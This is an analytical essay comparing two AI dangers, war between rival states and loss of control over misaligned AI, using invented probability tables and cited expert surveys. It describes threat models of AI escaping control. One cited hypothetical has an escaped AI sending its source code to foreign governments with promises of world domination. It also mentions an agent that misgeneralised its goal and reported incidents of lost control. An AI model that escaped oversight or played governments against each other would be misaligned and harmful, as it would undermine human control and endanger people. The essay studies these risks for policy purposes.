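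Misalignment is easier to deal with in the slow phase, because people have time to test each model and the models are too weak to resist correction. In the fast phase, a new generation might arrive before anyone had finished testing the last, and any flaw could pass from one generation to the next. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the practitioners' survey, found no agreement on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

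This example uses invented numbers to show how this could divide the risk. The slow phase lasts three years, with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophic war each month. Developers produce six generations of AI during this phase, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of escaping control. In the fast phase, which lasts six months, the chance of war rises to 1 per cent a month, and developers produce a new generation every month, each with a 3 per cent chance of escaping.

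| Invented example | Chance of war | Chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow phase, three years | 7% | 1% |
| Fast phase, six months | 6% | 17% |
| Fast phase stretched to two years | 21% | 6% |
| Fast phase stretched to two years, with half the monthly risk of war | 11% | 6% |

In the third row, developers spread the same six generations over two years. They have four months to test each one instead of one month, which I assume cuts the chance of escape to 1 per cent per generation.

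Loss of control becomes much less likely, but the standoff lasts four times as long and war becomes more likely. The chance of war, loss of control or both during the fast phase rises from 22 to 26 per cent. If the governments also halve the monthly risk of war, the combined chance falls to about 17 per cent.

This helps explain why Kreps, who worries more about frightened governments, favours speed, while Amodei, who worries more about untested systems, wants to slow down. In the example, a slowdown reduces the total danger only if it comes with measures to keep the peace. The slowdown might itself help keep the peace if it reassured the rival.

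Both dangers could continue after the fast phase. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* that AI could cause a catastrophe at several stages, including long after the first AGI.

### How each danger can cause the other

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race cuts into safety work and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for states to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. They also expect developers to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If five projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 per cent.

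Misalignment could start a war. CNAS (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. A military system might similarly learn to win battles without regard for escalation, and its developers might not notice until a real crisis.

An escaped AI could also exploit the rivalry between states. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that such an AI might send its source code to foreign governments, with engineering instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race would have the most reason to accept.

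Fear of a rival's misaligned AI is a motive for attack, but a government can reduce this danger by helping its rival with alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same interest in sharing ways to align AI, because none gains if a rival loses control of its AI.

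Sharing alignment research has a drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI that reliably obeys people is also easier for them to misuse, and the United States might use one to dominate China. In the earlier example, China expected a loss of 20 from American dominance and 10 from an escaped American AI. Suppose better alignment cuts the chance of escape from 10 to 5 per cent and raises the chance of dominance from 50 to 55 per cent. China's expected loss from dominance rises to 22 and its loss from an escape falls to 5, so the total falls from 30 to 27. Sharing alignment research therefore weakens China's motive to attack as long as China considers an escape worse than American dominance.

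Sabotage could reduce the risk of misalignment by giving safety researchers more time. But it might damage the computers they use, and a developer that moved its work to a secret site would probably shut out independent evaluators. If a model misbehaved, its developer might blame a rival's tampering and overlook a flaw in its own training, or the government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

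If governments agreed that superintelligence would probably escape control, they would have less reason to want it. In the earlier example, a state that valued superintelligence at 40 and faced sabotage that worked half the time would give up only if successful sabotage also caused it a loss of more than 40. If the state believed that its own AI had a 20 per cent chance of escaping and causing a loss of 100, the expected value of building superintelligence would fall to 12, and a loss of more than 12 from sabotage would be enough to deter it. Above a 29 per cent chance of escape, the state would not want to build superintelligence even without a threat of sabotage, provided that nobody else built it.

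That proviso is a serious obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Elon Musk's warning that AI threatens civilisation's existence. Both men run companies that build frontier AI. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he thinks it would happen without him.

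### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 75 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among several explanations. The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three explanations that involved misaligned AI. Another explanation was a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse, and its median was between 10 and 12.5 per cent.

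These researchers therefore considered misalignment much more likely than war to cause an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed a billion people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects would not have counted as one. The respondents also disagreed widely, and each explanation received a probability of 70 per cent or more from at least one of them. Most worked at organisations concerned with AI risk, and all answered before today's AI systems existed.

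Saeri, Graham and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, within five years. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. The table gives average probabilities for three of the 24 risks. The figure for misalignment without new measures is approximate.

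| Risk | No new measures | Practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

On this definition, misalignment no longer stands out. But none of the categories is specifically war between states. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes attacks by terrorists and criminals, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The experts rated only risks they knew about, which may have made them more worried than other experts would be. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

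The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 used a much higher threshold, a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The forecasts are conditional on these scenarios, so they do not give an overall risk without an estimate of how likely each scenario is. The institute once reported that the panel gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events, and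 the institute corrected its report after comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, pointed out the error.

With rapid progress, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent and attributes about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30 per cent. Someone who held all these median views would put the risk from other causes at about 5 per cent in both scenarios. This suggests either that the experts do not think rapid AI progress makes an ordinary great-power war much more likely, or that they counted wars over AI as AI-related. The institute's wording is consistent with both explanations, since it calls the catastrophe "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another.

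The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 40 per cent of the national security practitioners surveyed saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths by 2050. Among those who gave both an estimate of this risk and the level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. In the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, one of the survey's organisers says that developers lost control of frontier models in several incidents after the survey closed, and that these incidents would probably have influenced the answers.

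Answers also depend heavily on who responds. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of about 50 per cent on a similar question before the event began. Wording can matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that when the 2023 survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, the median forecast date moved by more than 69 years.

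### Why simple shares mislead

A catastrophe can have several causes. Suppose fear of China leads an American company to skip safety tests, its AI escapes, and China bombs American data centres to stop it. One forecaster might attribute this to misalignment, another to war, and a third to the race.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. Misalignment alone accounts for 8 percentage points, conflict alone accounts for 4, and the other 8 require both. Misalignment then plays a part in 80 per cent of the catastrophes and conflict in 60 per cent. If survey respondents had to choose one cause for each catastrophe, one could attribute 80 per cent to misalignment and 20 per cent to conflict, while another could answer 40 and 60. They would agree about what would happen and differ only in how they classified the catastrophes that require both causes.

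For a government deciding what to do, it is more useful to ask how much each remedy would reduce the risk. In this example, solving alignment would remove 16 points and preventing conflict would remove 12. The two reductions add up to more than the total risk of 20 points because either remedy would prevent the catastrophes that need both causes.

The published estimates have the same problem. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios partly overlapped. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5 per cent. These add up to more than 200 per cent, so they cannot be shares of one total. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, and they note that the risks probably rise and fall together.

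Other estimates leave the overlap out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied the probabilities of several steps to estimate about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. He excluded cases in which people misuse power that AI gives them, so his estimate does not cover the total risk from AI.

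The comparison is also complicated by timing, because an earlier catastrophe can prevent a later one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a war that ends advanced AI development, and a 25 per cent chance of losing control of AI if no such war happens. The possibility of war then lowers the overall chance of losing control to 20 per cent, without making AI any safer.

### Racing and restraint compared

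A last example, again with invented numbers, compares racing with restraint from the American point of view. War and loss of control each count as a loss of 100, and defeat counts as 40. Each catastrophe belongs to only one column, so that none is counted twice.

| Invented example | War | Loss of control | Defeat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States races | 6% | 20% | 10% | 30 |
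| The United States holds back and China slows down too | 3% | 6% | 15% | 15 |
| The United States holds back and China races | 3% | 17% | 40% | 36 |

If China is equally likely to slow down or race, the United States has a lower expected loss from holding back (25.5) than from racing. If the chance that China slows down is below about 29 per cent, racing has the lower expected loss. China's response matters this much because American restraint does little to prevent a loss of control if China keeps racing.

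The harm from defeat can also reverse the ranking. If there is an even chance that China slows down, racing becomes the better choice when defeat is more than about two-thirds as bad as nuclear war. A government that believes defeat would mean permanent foreign rule might well think it is that bad.

The worse a loss of control would be, the stronger the case for American restraint. If it would be more than three times as bad as nuclear war, the United States does better to hold back even if China is certain to race, because restraint still lowers the chance of losing control from 20 to 17 per cent. Someone who thinks American restraint would not lower that chance at all would reject this conclusion, however bad they thought a loss of control would be.

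The risk of war makes less difference here. With an even chance that China slows down, holding back would still be slightly better than racing if there were no risk of war. The risk of war would reverse the ranking only if restraint made war more likely, which could happen if slower progress prolonged a dangerous standoff. If the chance of war under restraint were 8 per cent instead of 3, holding back would have an expected loss of 30.5, and racing would be slightly better.
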